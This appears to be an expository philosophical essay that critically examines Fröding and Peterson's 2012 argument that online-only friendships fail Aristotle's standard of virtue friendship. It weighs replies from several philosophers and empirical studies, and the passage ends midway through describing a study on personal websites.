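# Fröding and Peterson's "Why virtual friendship is no genuine friendship" (2012)

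## The paper's claim and the theory of friendship behind it

In *Why virtual friendship is no genuine friendship* (2012), Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson argue that people who know each other only or almost only through the internet cannot have the best kind of friendship. They take their idea of the best kind from Aristotle, and they think a friendship that fails his test has less moral value as a result. Both are philosophers, and Peterson worked at Eindhoven University of Technology at the time. The paper appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology* (volume 14, issue 3, pages 201–207), in a September 2012 special issue on online friendship whose *Introduction* is subtitled "One thousand friends".

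Fröding and Peterson thought many users of Facebook, MSN and the Dutch social network Hyves wrongly saw these sites as a key to meaningful relationships. The average European Facebook user then had 139 friends on the site.

### The dispute they joined

Cocking and Matthews had already argued in the same journal, in *Unreal Friends?* (2000), that close friendship is "simply psychologically impossible" in a purely virtual setting. Their claim covered only friendships formed from scratch through text, which at the time meant email and chatrooms. They left open whether two-way video could support a friendship, and they did not ask how the internet affects existing friendships. They also set aside liars and frauds, and discussed only sincere people who really want to be friends.

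Cocking and Matthews argue that friends have to interpret each other, which is harder for people who only write to each other. I notice that my friend turns anxious when her former partner enters the room, so I make a joke or get her out of there. I notice how excited she gets about football, so I suggest a match. Affection, care and shared activity all depend on such interpretation, and much of the evidence for it is involuntary, such as a blush, a tone of voice or a suppressed smile. Text removes most of this evidence and leaves what the writer chooses to disclose. Someone who has three deadlocks on her front door and thinks this is merely prudent cannot tell an email friend that she is paranoid about her safety, because she does not know it. A visitor who watches her fuss over the locks would see it at once. Cocking and Matthews add that friends partly form each other's characters by interpreting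 and responding to each other, for instance when teasing gets someone to accept a trait he used to hide. Friends who only write to each other would then also miss some of this influence.

Cocking and Matthews consider whether two correspondents could get around the medium's limits by taking great pains to report everything it leaves out, including their failings and spontaneous reactions. They reply that these "diligent disclosers" couldn't report what they are unaware of, and that reporting a reaction would itself spoil it. A written account of rolling one's eyes at a sarcastic remark, for example, mostly loses the playfulness of the gesture. They admit that friendship by text remains logically possible for creatures with a psychology very unlike ours. They also grant that online contact has real benefits, since it gives very shy people and people with certain disabilities a gentler way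 into social life, and gives anyone time to think before accepting a bad invitation.

Adam Briggle answered Cocking and Matthews in 2008 by accepting their criteria for close friendship but arguing that online friendships can meet them. He argued that life offline has its own distortions. People can be constrained and insincere in person, and distance can give them the courage to be candid. Conversation is often hasty and shallow, while written correspondence slows people down and makes them more attentive to their own character and their friend's. Close friendships may still fail to develop online, but not for the reasons Cocking and Matthews gave.

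Unlike Cocking and Matthews, Fröding and Peterson accept that virtual friendship is possible and counts as a form of friendship. But they dispute its moral worth, and take themselves to be contradicting Briggle, who they say thinks virtual friendships are often morally more valuable than others. That may overstate the disagreement, because the sentence they quote from Briggle is about friendships "of equal or greater closeness", and moral value follows from closeness only with a further premise. Briggle could be right about how close correspondents become, and Fröding and Peterson about what the friendship is worth. They get the further premise from Aristotle, whom Cocking and Matthews had mentioned only as one of several theorists of friendship.

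### Aristotle on friendship

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls friendship a virtue, or something that implies virtue, and thinks that no one would choose to live without friends even with every other good. He devotes two of the work's ten books, VIII and IX, to friendship. Fowers (2025) connects this unusually large share with Aristotle's view that the point of ethics is a good life, whereas many contemporary moral theories start from right action and rules. So when Fröding and Peterson deny that a friendship is morally valuable, they are mainly asking how far it belongs to a good life between good people, not whether anyone has broken a rule.

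Book VIII, chapter 2 gives the general definition. Two people are friends when each feels affection for the other and wishes the other well for the other's own sake, and both know this. The definition excludes fondness for things. Trujillo explains in *Aristotle on Friendship* that we cannot be friends with wine, however much we like it, because wine does not love us back. The definition also excludes two people who wish each other well but do not know that the goodwill is returned.

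In the next chapter Aristotle divides friendships by what each person loves in the other:

- In a friendship of utility, each loves the other for some benefit. Colleagues are a modern example.
- In a friendship of pleasure, each enjoys the other's company. We like witty people because they are pleasant, Aristotle observes, whatever their character.
- In a friendship of virtue, each loves the other for being a good person.

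Friendships based on usefulness or pleasure tend to end when the benefit or the pleasure does. Virtue friendship lasts longer because character is more stable than usefulness or charm, but it is rare and slow to form. Aristotle cites the proverb that people do not know each other until they have "eaten salt together".

A virtue friendship is usually pleasant and useful too, and is no worse for it. In Fröding and Peterson's version, you should find your friend pleasant and useful because you love him, and not pick him because he makes you laugh, buys you expensive chocolates or can get you the best seats at the opera.

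Aristotle also calls the friend "another self", and Fröding and Peterson rely heavily on this idea. People see their neighbours' actions more clearly than their own. A good friend resembles me in character but is separate enough from me that I can see him objectively, so I learn what I am like by watching him. Since people change, they have to maintain their friendships to keep knowing themselves. Helm, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* entry, describes how this can also improve a person. My friend makes a choice I would not have made, I wonder whether the difference reveals a flaw in me, and perhaps I correct it. Good friends also give each other occasions to act well, and they can tell each other hard truths.

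Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett have objected to the picture of the friend as a mirror. They argue that friends can be very different from each other, and that friends actively change one another, whereas a mirror is passive. This seems right about friendship in general, but it only slightly weakens Fröding and Peterson's argument. Fröding and Peterson need only the more modest claim that good friends learn about themselves and become better through each other, which can still be true if the friends differ and the influence is active.

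Aristotle's word *philia* covers much more than the English "friendship". It includes the bonds between parents and children, fellow citizens, business partners, and even a customer and the local cobbler, and Aristotle finds a trace of it between any two human beings. Given this breadth, Fröding and Peterson consider the objection that if a business contact is a friend, someone you write to every evening should be one too. They answer that Aristotle's theory emphasises mutual love and admiration, and that internet users often find it harder to make sure the feeling is mutual. This answer is weak, because they then concede that online friends can satisfy the demand for mutual recognition. They could have given the better answer that the cobbler is a friend only in a lesser sense, and that they deny virtual friends only the highest sense of friendship.

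### Are the lesser friendships really friendships?

Scholars disagree about how far friendship in the lesser sense falls short of friendship in the full sense. Aristotle says that good people are friends "simply", and that the others are friends "accidentally" and to the extent that they resemble the good. Friendship requires wishing someone well for his own sake, and it is not obvious how I can do that if I care about him only for what I get out of him.

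Walker (1979) argues in *Aristotle's Account of Friendship in the "Nicomachean Ethics"* that the three features listed in VIII.2 (affection, goodwill and awareness of both) are enough to make a friendship. Virtue friendship has them without qualification, and the other two kinds have them with one: these friends wish each other well *insofar as* they are useful, or pleasant. Walker finds a parallel in Aristotle's treatment of weakness of will. Someone who goes to excess over bodily pleasures against his better judgement is weak-willed without qualification, while someone who does the same over money is weak-willed "in respect of money". In both cases, we use the word because the qualified version still meets the definition in a way, but the qualification makes us doubt whether we should. So for Walker the lesser friendships may count as friendships, though not properly so.

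Fröding and Peterson list John Cooper, the most influential modern writer on the question, alongside Walker among those who argue, to various degrees, that the lesser kinds are not friendship proper. This has some basis but fits Cooper poorly. In *Reason and Emotion* (1999), Cooper calls friendship of character "the central and basic kind", and explains that Aristotle calls it perfect because it fully shows everything one reasonably expects of a friendship. But he also defends the lesser kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Friendship*, he reads the "because" in "I wish him well because he is useful" as causal. My friend's past usefulness has made me fond of him, so I now wish him well for his sake. A shopkeeper who starts doing small favours for a regular customer would be an example. On this reading, a friendship of utility contains real goodwill. Kenneth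 Alpern argues the opposite, that friends of utility and pleasure have no such disinterested concern, and Trujillo finds Aristotle "borderline incoherent" on the point.

Fröding and Peterson don't need to settle whether Cooper is right, since everyone in the dispute agrees that virtue friendship sets the standard. But the answer affects how much virtual friendships lack if the paper's conclusion is true. If Cooper is right, two people whose friendship falls well short of the best kind can still care about each other for the other's own sake.

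### The definitions and the three conditions

Fröding and Peterson call a friendship virtual if people carry it on over the internet and it "seldom or never is combined with real life interaction". They call a friendship traditional if it involves "substantial real life interaction". Old friends who message each other all day and also meet regularly therefore have a traditional friendship. Friends who see each other for one weekend a year do not clearly fit either definition, and the paper has no name for them.

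"Genuine friendship" works differently, because it is a title that a friendship has to earn. Fröding and Peterson claim that only traditional friendships can merit it "and thus qualify as morally valuable". Plenty of traditional friendships will not merit it either, including most of those between drinking companions. For a friendship to be of the best kind, they say, it must satisfy three conditions:

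- (i) the friends mutually recognise the friendship, and they are two adult humans of equal standing;
- (ii) they spend time together, principally engaging in *theoria*, which is Aristotle's word for contemplation and which Fröding and Peterson apply to the reflection that virtuous friends share;
- (iii) their love and admiration for each other rest on the virtues that each recognises in the other.

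Fröding and Peterson concede that a virtual friendship can meet (i), and say no more about it. They argue that it fails (ii), because online contact offers too narrow a range of shared situations, and above all (iii), because online friends admire each other on incomplete information. Since a genuine friendship has to meet all three conditions, failing either (ii) or (iii) would be enough for their conclusion, so anyone who wants to show that a virtual friendship can be genuine has to answer both arguments.

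Fröding and Peterson also compiled the three conditions themselves. In the lines they cite (1157b25–30), Aristotle calls the friendship of good people friendship in the fullest sense, but he gives no such list and does not mention contemplation. In a footnote, they claim only to offer a possible reading of Aristotle that fits the overall structure of his theory, not the "true" or "correct" one. Their conclusion that virtual friendship is not genuine friendship therefore depends on understanding friendship in this broadly Aristotelian way. So far, they have given readers who prefer another interpretation of Aristotle, or another theory of friendship, no reason to accept that conclusion.

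Fröding and Peterson are also somewhat inconsistent about how much they conclude. In places they say that virtual friendship is less valuable than other friendships, and elsewhere that only traditional friendship is morally valuable at all. The first claim follows fairly directly if virtual friendship fails the conditions. The second also requires that friendships below the top rank have no moral value, but they themselves call all three of Aristotle's kinds worthwhile to some extent.

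Fröding and Peterson have no objection to starting a friendship on a social network, and they note that people who first meet there can later become genuine friends or even life partners. They also think such sites are useful for keeping up a friendship when the friends are short of time or live far apart. But they ask that the friends supplement the online contact with a substantial amount of time together in person.

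## Whether online friends can share a life

Fröding and Peterson's condition (ii) requires friends to spend time together, mainly in *theoria* (contemplation). They accept that two people can contemplate things together online, but they doubt that people who meet only online will have enough to contemplate.

### The argument from variety

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Friends of the best kind spend time together, principally in *theoria*.
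2. *Theoria* needs a mixture of topics, base ones as well as lofty ones.
3. In person, people stumble into new and unexpected situations and have to deal with them on the spot. Online, they choose when to engage, and tend to choose moments when they are cheerful, unhurried and alone.
4. Online friends therefore face fewer kinds of situation, which gives them fewer topics.
5. So online contact is too restricted for *theoria*, and virtual friendship fails condition (ii).

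When friends are together in person, unplanned events give them things to talk about that they might not discuss online. Suppose the last train home doesn't come, and two friends have to spend the night in a station. One of them shouts at the clerk, and by morning they have talked about anger, whether she owes the clerk an apology, and where to find coffee. If they had instead arranged a video call for that evening, the stranded friend would probably have cancelled it. Fröding and Peterson add that people who can plan what they disclose tend to leave out their flaws, which narrows the range of topics further.

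Premises 1 to 4 support Fröding and Peterson's comparative claim that friendship in person is "more conducive to theoria than its virtual counterpart". To get from there to step 5, they would have to say how much variety *theoria* needs and show that online friends have less than that, but they do neither.

Fröding and Peterson also concede that this argument depends on the limits of current technology, and that their concerns about condition (ii) "would be silenced" if future technology overcomes those limits. It is not clear which technology would do this. They object that people choose when to be in contact, and a sharper picture or better sound would not change that. The technology would have to put both friends in the same situation and make it awkward to leave.

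### What Aristotle asks for

Fröding and Peterson support premise 2 with a story from Aristotle's *Parts of Animals* (I.5). Visitors to the philosopher Heraclitus hesitate when they find him warming himself by the oven, and he urges them to come in, because there are gods there too. Fröding and Peterson take Heraclitus to be recommending animals as a subject for philosophy, and the kitchen as a place to discuss them. But Heraclitus doesn't mention animals. Aristotle tells the story to encourage readers who find the humbler animals too disgusting to study. The passage isn't about friendship, and it shows only that lowly subjects deserve attention, not that friends must discuss them. If anything, the story helps defenders of online friendship, because its point is that we shouldn't be put off by an unpromising place.

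Premise 1 is also doubtful. Near the end of Book IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1172a), Aristotle says that friends want to share whatever they value most in life, so some drink together, some play dice, and others exercise, hunt or do philosophy. Philosophy is only one of his examples. Fröding and Peterson could reply that virtuous people value contemplation most, since in Book X Aristotle ranks it as the highest activity. Kristján Kristjánsson, a philosopher who defends online friendship, agrees with them that Aristotle thinks philosophical conversation does the most to build character. But Aristotle also says in Book X that a wise person can contemplate alone, though perhaps better with company, so contemplation is an odd choice for the activity friends most need each other for.

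Aristotle uses a verb related to *theoria* when he explains why a happy person needs friends (1169b), but there it means something closer to watching. He says in that passage that we can see our neighbours' actions more clearly than our own. If condition (ii) is about *theoria* in this sense, a shortage of topics matters much less than whether online friends can see each other act.

If condition (ii) requires only that friends share what they love most, whether online friends can meet it depends on what that is. Two chess players can play each other over the internet and two philosophers can argue, but two people who live for hunting can't hunt together there.

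Aristotle says in Book VIII (1157b) that nothing is so characteristic of friends as living together, and that friends who are apart are only disposed to act as friends. Distance interrupts the activity without ending the friendship, but a long absence seems to make people forget it, and he quotes a proverb that lack of conversation has broken up many friendships. *Friendship theory*, an overview of philosophical and sociological work, reports Suzanne Stern-Gillet's view that friendships of utility and pleasure are processes, while virtue friendships are activities, which helps explain why absence matters so much. Fowers similarly argues that time together is part of a strong friendship as well as a means of forming one. Online friends therefore need something they can do together while apart, and a record of facts about each other won't replace it.

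### Conversation as a shared life

In 2014 Alexis Elder argued that online friends can share a life, because a shared life consists of the distinctively human parts of life, especially reasoning, play and the exchange of ideas. She relies on Aristotle's remark (Book IX, 1170b) that living together, for human beings, means sharing conversation and thought, not feeding in the same place as cattle do. Elder writes that friends "needn't be grazing in the same field". On this view, friends who tell each other about their day online are living together in the relevant sense.

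This is a good reading of what Aristotle values in a shared life, but the remark about cattle doesn't prove as much as Elder needs. Aristotle says that being in the same place is not enough for a shared life, which leaves open that it is necessary. On the other hand, according to the proverb in Book VIII, friendships end for lack of conversation, which the internet can supply. Elder also accepts that people might be badly off if none of their friendships involved physical presence, but she claims that a particular friendship can be excellent without it.

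Kaliarnta (2016), in *Using Aristotle's theory of friendship to classify online friendships*, sides with Elder and argues that Aristotle required physical company because friends who lived apart in his day could not hold discussions. This is overstated, since the Greeks wrote letters, though a slow exchange of letters is a poor substitute for talk. Her examples of what friends can now do at a distance are more persuasive, such as listening to the same music and comparing reactions, touring a virtual museum, or watching each other's graduation by webcam.

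Kaliarnta also asks why critics of online friendship accept existing friendships that continue over the internet. If a shared life requires physical presence, old friends on different continents don't have one either. The critics can answer that these friends already know each other's character from years spent together. But then physical presence matters as a way of getting to know someone, which is the subject of condition (iii), so condition (ii) adds little. Fröding and Peterson avoid part of this problem because they want friends to go on meeting in person, but they still need to explain what the later meetings are for.

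### Acting together in a game

Much of this dispute is about conversation, but the friends Aristotle describes also hunt and play dice together. Nick Munn argued in 2012 that massively multiplayer online role-playing games let people act together online, where many players control characters in a single lasting virtual world. Players of *World of Warcraft*, for example, form a group to fight an enemy group or retrieve a valuable amulet, and coordinate by text or voice. Munn thinks that in doing this they show each other their own character and desires, and get better at cooperation and patience as well as at the game.

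Online games are a problem for premise 3, because players have to respond immediately when a plan fails or somebody panics or runs off with the treasure. A player can log off, but that lets the group down. *World of Warcraft* came out in 2004, so the technology that Fröding and Peterson said could answer their worry may have existed eight years before their paper.

Players can show some virtues in a game more fully than others. Facing a dragon takes little courage when it can't hurt you, but patience with a clumsy beginner is real patience because the beginner is a real person. Kristjánsson gives the example of Mats Steen, who had Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually weakens the muscles. Steen spent up to 20,000 hours in *World of Warcraft* and made many close friends there before he died young.

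Cole and Griffiths (2007), in *Social interactions in massively multiplayer online role-playing gamers*, surveyed 912 players from 45 countries and found that high percentages had made lifelong friends or partners through these games. The players volunteered for the survey, so people who had formed such relationships may be overrepresented, and players who call someone a lifelong friend are not applying Aristotle's test. Still, the survey makes it hard to believe that playing together produces only passing acquaintances.

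Munn sharply distinguished games from older forms of online contact. He thought that email, chat and social media could sustain a friendship but not start one, because their users share no activity apart from the communication itself. *Virtually Friends* (2014) casts doubt on this. It draws on 65 interviews with residents of Second Life, a virtual world where people can open shops, visit restaurants and join clubs. Friendships were common there, but they did not necessarily depend on shared activities or on being in the same virtual place. Friends relied heavily on frequent text messages. So Munn may be right that friendships can form online, but he may overstate the role of joint action.

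Munn later took a more permissive view. In *Good Friendships Improve Our Lives. But Can Virtual Friendships Be Good?*, he and Weijers argue that some penpals who never met were surely good friends, so friendship doesn't require physical presence. They define friendship as a relationship with a clear majority of positive interactions between people who have positive intentions towards each other. That definition is broad enough to include a customer and a cheerful coffee seller. Fröding and Peterson never denied that online friends are friends in some sense, so showing that they meet this definition doesn't refute the claim about the best kind of friendship.

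### Seeing what a friend does

In 2012 Michael McFall defended Aristotle's demand that friends live together. He allows that technology can help an existing friendship of character, but argues that friends cannot create and sustain one entirely through it. He bases this on a distinction between two ways of learning about a friend's experiences. In *single-filtered* communication, I am present and perceive what happens to my friend, filtered only by my own interpretation. In *multi-filtered* communication, my friend interprets the experience first and then tells me about it. This argument has little to do with the number of topics friends discuss.

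In the railway station, the friend on the next bench hears the shouting. A friend who wasn't there may read the next day, in a perfectly sincere message, that the clerk was useless and that somebody had to stand up to him. Only the friend who was there is in a good position to say that the clerk had done nothing wrong, and McFall thinks friends of character improve each other through this kind of response. He grants that people can now share many of Aristotle's activities online, but says they cannot transfer the opportunity for moral reflection and improvement "as easily".

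That wording is more modest than McFall's conclusion. If moral improvement is harder online, online friendships of character should be rarer or slower to form, but he says they cannot exist. He regards Skype, the video-calling service, as the greatest threat to his view. Games threaten it too, because when a player abandons the group, her friends see her do it before she can explain herself. They observe her conduct directly, though only her conduct in the game.

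Kristjánsson objects that nobody has unfiltered access to another person's self, because people interpret themselves and each other even when they are in the same room. This is true, but McFall needs only the claim that someone who watched an argument can check the account of someone who took part in it. The witness can still do this even though both people interpret what happened.

Kristjánsson has a stronger objection to Fröding and Peterson. He calls their claim about variety "a dubious empirical claim" and says that he finds more to think about in the articles his philosophical friends post on Facebook than he would while playing dice or hunting with them. His only evidence is his own experience as a philosopher with philosophical friends, but Fröding and Peterson offer no data either. Facebook gives friends plenty to discuss, though reading an article about cruelty is different from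 seeing a friend be cruel. Unexpected situations are valuable mainly because they show how a friend behaves, which is McFall's point.

### Voltaire and Catherine the Great

Kristjánsson's main argument starts from a friendship conducted entirely by post. Voltaire, the French philosopher, and Catherine the Great, Empress of Russia, began to correspond in 1763 and never met. Their surviving letters are 74 from her and 91 from him, and 71 of the 165 date from 1770 and 1771. Kristjánsson argues that if letters were enough for a virtue friendship, email should be too, since it can do what letters did and people can add instant messages, video calls and games.

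He goes through Aristotle's marks of the best friendship one by one. Voltaire and Catherine discussed philosophy, art, literature, politics and practical matters. They exchanged books, paintings, advice, and nuts and plants from Siberia. When Voltaire built a watch factory at Ferney to employ refugees from Geneva, Catherine bought many of the watches. She worried about his health, and he worried about her reforms. After his death she mourned "a great man who loved me so much".

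One obvious weakness of the case is flattery. Voltaire called Catherine "empress Saint Catherine" and described her portrait as a shrine. Kristjánsson replies that learned people of the time routinely wrote like this, and that real sympathy appears once we set the flattery aside. He also finds no visible sign of self-censorship in the letters, but successful self-censorship would leave none, and both of them had reasons to please. Catherine had taken the throne in a coup the year before the correspondence began, and praise from Europe's most famous writer was valuable to her, while Voltaire had watches to sell. None of this proves that the affection was false, since a virtue friendship can also be useful, but it makes the letters weak evidence for what each of them loved in the other.

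The other weakness is the difference in power. Fröding and Peterson's condition (i) requires equal standing, and Catherine ruled an empire. Kristjánsson answers that Voltaire's intellectual standing may have balanced her political standing, and that Aristotle allows friendships between unequals if the better person receives more love than he gives. This addresses the formal requirement but not the effect of power on frankness, because a man who hopes for an empress's favour has a reason to soften his criticism. The letters do contain some criticism, which one historian compared to "a drop of acid in a bonbon", so Voltaire and Catherine were not merely admirers of each other. But it is hard to tell whether there was enough criticism to improve either friend's character.

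I would not rest the case for online virtue friendship on Voltaire and Catherine. But their letters count against the argument from variety even if they were never virtue friends. Letter writers have even more control over the timing of contact than people who chat online, since they can put down the pen for a week. Voltaire and Catherine still wrote about topics ranging from philosophy to watches, so such control evidently doesn't have to leave friends short of topics.

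Kristjánsson also mentions correspondents who fell out once they met, such as Groucho Marx and T. S. Eliot. He thinks text makes it harder to judge whether one's criticism of a friend is too soft or too harsh. He regards these as stronger versions of problems that all friendships have, so he doesn't think they prevent a friendship by email from being of the best kind.

### The best online friendship compared with the best friendship

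Grasso (2025), in *Disembodied friendship*, accepts that an entirely virtual virtue friendship is possible, but thinks its defenders have answered the worry about bodies too quickly. He considers the more common case of friends who used to see each other in person but now live far apart and keep in touch through technology. They can still be virtue friends, but the medium limits what they can experience together and makes the friendship harder to maintain, so they need more discipline "for a diminished experience". He concludes that the fullest possible virtual friendship is a lesser friendship than the fullest possible traditional one.

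Grasso's argument supports the more careful version of Fröding and Peterson's conclusion, that virtual friendship is less valuable than friendship in person, but it doesn't rely on their conditions. He thinks an online friendship can meet Aristotle's standard for virtue friendship and still lack something the same two people would have if they lived near each other. His argument also seems less likely to stop applying as technology improves, at least while the friends remain physically apart.

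This comparison doesn't support the stronger conclusion that virtual friendship is not genuine. It also doesn't show which of two particular friendships is better, because it covers only the best of each kind. Even if the best offline friendships are better than the best online ones, two attentive correspondents could easily have a better friendship than two neighbours who watch football together and never talk about anything else.

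### What long online friendships are like

For *I'm Petting the Laptop, Which Has You Inside It* (2025), Yong, Milton and colleagues interviewed 25 people, aged 16 to 37, about a close friend whom they had met online and knew mainly through the internet. The friendships had lasted from 10 months to 14 years, averaging about five years. Each interview took about 90 minutes, and participants drew a timeline of what they and the friend had done together and which platforms they had used.

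All of them remembered coming to feel that the friend had always been part of their life. Yong and colleagues call this "temporal constancy" and trace it to routines and shared projects. Some friends messaged throughout the day. One pair edited each other's drafts for months during a writing challenge and ended up talking every day, and another participant described building a village with others in *Minecraft*. Some friends stayed home to keep a participant company through a bad period, and some pairs first spoke aloud because one friend was bedridden or in distress. These friends don't seem to have kept in touch only when they were in a good mood.

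The interviews are good evidence that some online friends have long histories together, do things jointly and make themselves available at inconvenient times. They don't show how common this is, because Yong and colleagues recruited mainly through online communities, accepted only people who already had a close online friend, and asked them about the friend they felt closest to. Fröding and Peterson say that online contact is *unlikely* to bring about *theoria*, and interviews with 25 people chosen for their successful friendships can't refute that. The study also has no comparison group of friends who meet in person, and it did not test whether anyone loved their friend for good character.

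One interview even fits Fröding and Peterson's description of online contact as controlled. A participant met her friend through comments on fan fiction, and because they had started anonymously, they took years to tell each other ordinary things. She learned of her friend's birthday only from a photograph posted on the day.

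## Whether online friends can know each other well enough

Fröding and Peterson's main objection to virtual friendship is that it fails condition (iii), which requires friends to love and admire each other for their virtues. They worry mainly that even honest people get an incomplete picture of each other online. They are less worried about liars, since they think people who are virtuous, or at least trying to be, would not be tempted to give false information about themselves.

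### Loving parts of a friend

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Genuine love and admiration require honesty, and each friend must see the other as she is, without idealising her.
2. Online, people control when, how and for how long they are in contact.
3. So they show themselves only in certain situations, even if they don't intend to.
4. Each friend therefore misses important and perhaps difficult sides of the other, doesn't realise this, and comes to love parts of her "rather than the whole of her".
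5. A friendship that rests on such limited information fails condition (iii), even if the hidden traits are as good as the known ones.

Fröding and Peterson illustrate this with a story. Alice and Betty meet online, get on at once and soon chat nearly every day. They share intimate secrets and exchange holiday pictures. After a couple of months, Alice notices that Betty is never available on Wednesday and Friday afternoons, the only afternoons Alice has free. When Alice asks why, Betty becomes evasive and snappy, and Alice is hurt. The next Wednesday, Alice swims at the community pool and recognises Betty from the pictures. Betty is exercising in the water with a physiotherapist. A traffic accident has left her with a painful impairment that makes it hard for her to go to bars, clubs and restaurants. She is embarrassed about it and didn't want Alice to think of her as different from other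 women their age.

Fröding and Peterson find Betty's secrecy understandable. But they conclude that Alice's judgement of Betty was ill founded, regardless of how Alice would have reacted to the truth, and that the friendship therefore failed condition (iii). They also take the story to show that online life by its nature gives people more opportunities to withhold or distort information.

Step 5 requires more than condition (iii) does. If Alice admires Betty's kindness, and Betty really is kind, Alice's admiration is based on a virtue she recognises in Betty. To exclude this friendship, Fröding and Peterson must also require friends to know each other's whole character. They could find support in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle says that full virtue requires practical wisdom (the ability to judge well what to do in particular situations) and that anyone who has practical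 wisdom has all the virtues. A serious hidden vice would then mean that Betty's kindness was not full virtue. But this doesn't help when the hidden traits are good, because Alice is then right about Betty.

Aristotle puts more weight on trust tested over time. In Book VIII (1157a) he says slander doesn't easily damage the friendship of good people, because it is hard to believe gossip about someone you have tested yourself over many years. Alice has known Betty for a couple of months, which would be too short for a friendship of the best kind even if they had met at the pool.

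### Is it wrong to hold things back?

Fröding and Peterson make two further claims, which are more about the friends' virtue than their knowledge of each other. They say that withholding relevant information is "in itself vicious", and that someone who admires a friend on the basis of such incomplete information shows poor judgement and a lack of practical wisdom, so she cannot be fully virtuous.

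The claim about vice fits poorly with the rest of Fröding and Peterson's argument. They set lying aside because virtuous people would not be tempted to lie. If withholding relevant information is also a vice, virtuous people wouldn't do that either, and the extra opportunities to do it online would be no danger to them. That leaves people who hide things unintentionally, for example because they only go online when they are in a good mood. But Aristotle ties vice to choice, so it is hard to see how someone could be vicious merely for failing to notice this pattern. He also doesn't ask people to disclose everything. In Book IV, he places the virtue of truthfulness between boasting and understating one's merits, and he is fairly mild about the second.

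The claim about practical wisdom holds only if the friends don't realise how little they know about each other. Someone who knows she has seen only one side of her friend, and keeps an open mind about the rest, is judging well. Betty may also be judging well when she looks for friends online, given how hard it is for her to go out.

### What does an injury have to do with character?

Kaliarnta asks why learning that a friend is disabled should reduce the friendship's moral significance. Condition (iii) is about virtues, and a damaged leg is neither a virtue nor a vice. Similarly, Bülow and Felix (2014) suggest in *On Friendship Between Online Equals* that Alice may be mistaken if she thinks that not knowing about the impairment distorted the friendship, as though Betty's moral character came from the impairment.

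Fröding and Peterson could reply that Betty's way of living with the injury does reveal her character. She goes to her exercises twice a week despite the pain, which Alice would have reason to admire. She also doesn't trust Alice to see her as the same person after learning about the injury. A close friend would want to know both things.

This is a good reply, but it weakens the story as a case against the internet. Alice did see one of Betty's faults online when Betty snapped at her for asking about the missing afternoons. Betty could hardly have hidden this injury from someone she met in person, but people hide depression, debts and chronic pain from friends they see every week. The story is also about deliberate concealment, whereas the argument is meant to apply to people who aren't trying to hide anything.

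### People hold back in person too

Bülow and Felix give the example of a former convict who is ashamed of her past and doesn't tell new friends about it. They think this is normal, because most friends tell each other only some things at first and more as they become closer. They see no reason why this couldn't happen online. Briggle had described an accountant who can't quite be herself at work, in her volleyball team or in her poetry club, because the people in each place already have expectations of her.

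Some people are more open online. Bülow and Felix retell a true story from Sherry Turkle's book *Alone Together* (2011) about a man called Pete, who talks to a woman called Jade in Second Life. Pete has never met Jade and doesn't want to. His cholesterol medication isn't working well, and he is afraid to tell his wife because he thinks she would fret. He tells Jade instead, and says of Second Life, "This is where I feel most myself."

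Pete's case fits Briggle's view that distance can make people candid, but it doesn't show that Jade knows his character better than his wife does. Jade knows about his cholesterol and his fears, but what she knows about how he treats his wife comes only from him. He could also feel most himself with Jade while showing her only the parts of himself that he likes.

Fröding and Peterson can also accept that people hide things in person, because they claim that hiding things is easier online. Bülow and Felix agree that people can more easily conceal their health, marital status and facial expressions online. But they think online contact has its own involuntary cues, such as slips in a person's language, the hours she writes, whether she mostly comments on other people's posts, and how she reacts when her team loses a game.

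Kaliarnta adds that people can now check what an online friend tells them. They can search for the friend's name, look at the friend's other profiles or ask a mutual friend. She cites Elder's point that online conversations leave a written record, so if someone expresses one view to you and posts the opposite on Facebook, you can find out. Sometimes online information corrects an impression formed offline. In one of Kaliarnta's examples, a pleasant man from a painting group turns out to have a Facebook page full of sexist and homophobic posts.

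Some of Kaliarnta's other examples give weaker support to virtual friendship. She imagines a girl who claims on Facebook to love Jane Austen, and whose friends comment that she has never read any of the novels. These friends can contradict her because they know her offline. Their comments might also correct an online friend's impression of her, but that friend would be relying on knowledge that other people gained in person.

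### Equals online

Bülow and Felix also argue that virtual friendship has a value of its own, because some people can be equals online who would not be equals offline. Betty's impairment restricts her social life, and other people's prejudices and her own embarrassment make it harder for her to befriend people in person. Online, Bülow and Felix say, "her morally good character shines through", so she and Alice can recognise each other's goodness as equals. They conclude that the friendship can be genuine in Aristotle's sense, and that it probably wouldn't have begun if the two had met in person.

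This confuses two kinds of equality. Bülow and Felix themselves explain that perfect friends must be equally virtuous. Betty's virtue doesn't change when she closes her laptop, so if she and Alice are equally good people online, they are equally good people at the pool. But at the pool, Alice might not notice Betty's goodness, and Betty might not give her the chance. The internet may therefore let them discover that they are equally virtuous, but it doesn't make them so.

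In a footnote, Bülow and Felix deny that people with impairments lack good character offline. They say that some people, impaired or not, are "hindered" from establishing a good character offline but can establish one online. If "establishing" means showing it to others, the objection above stands. If it means developing it, they have a better case, because Aristotle thinks people become good by practising good actions. Someone who rarely leaves the house has fewer occasions to be generous or patient, and the internet may give her more. But the character she develops would then be hers offline as well.

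In Book VIII, Aristotle says that people cannot remain friends when a great gap opens between them in virtue, wealth or anything else, and that nobody expects to be friends with a god. An injury is not a gap of this kind, so his remark gives no reason to think that Alice and Betty couldn't have been friends in person.

Even so, Bülow and Felix have a good point about how friendships start. If people would have overlooked Betty in a bar, meeting in person would have told them less about her character than meeting online. Fröding and Peterson could accept this and still ask the two women to meet in person later.

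### Evidence about honesty online

The critics also cite psychological studies. In *e-Perceptions* (2004), Vazire and Gosling tested whether strangers can tell what people are like from their personal websites. They chose these sites because nearly every detail on them is deliberate, whereas a bedroom also contains traces its owner left by accident. This makes their study a fairly direct test of whether control over self-presentation leads to false impressions.

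Vazire and Gosling contacted 385 people whose sites were listed in Yahoo's directory, and 89 agreed to take part. They had saved every site before contacting its owner, so nobody could tidy it up for the study. Eleven students used each site to rate its owner on five broad personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. The researchers compared these ratings with the owners' ratings of themselves and with ratings by up to two people who knew each owner well. They also asked the owners what they would ideally be like, to see whether the sites flattered them.

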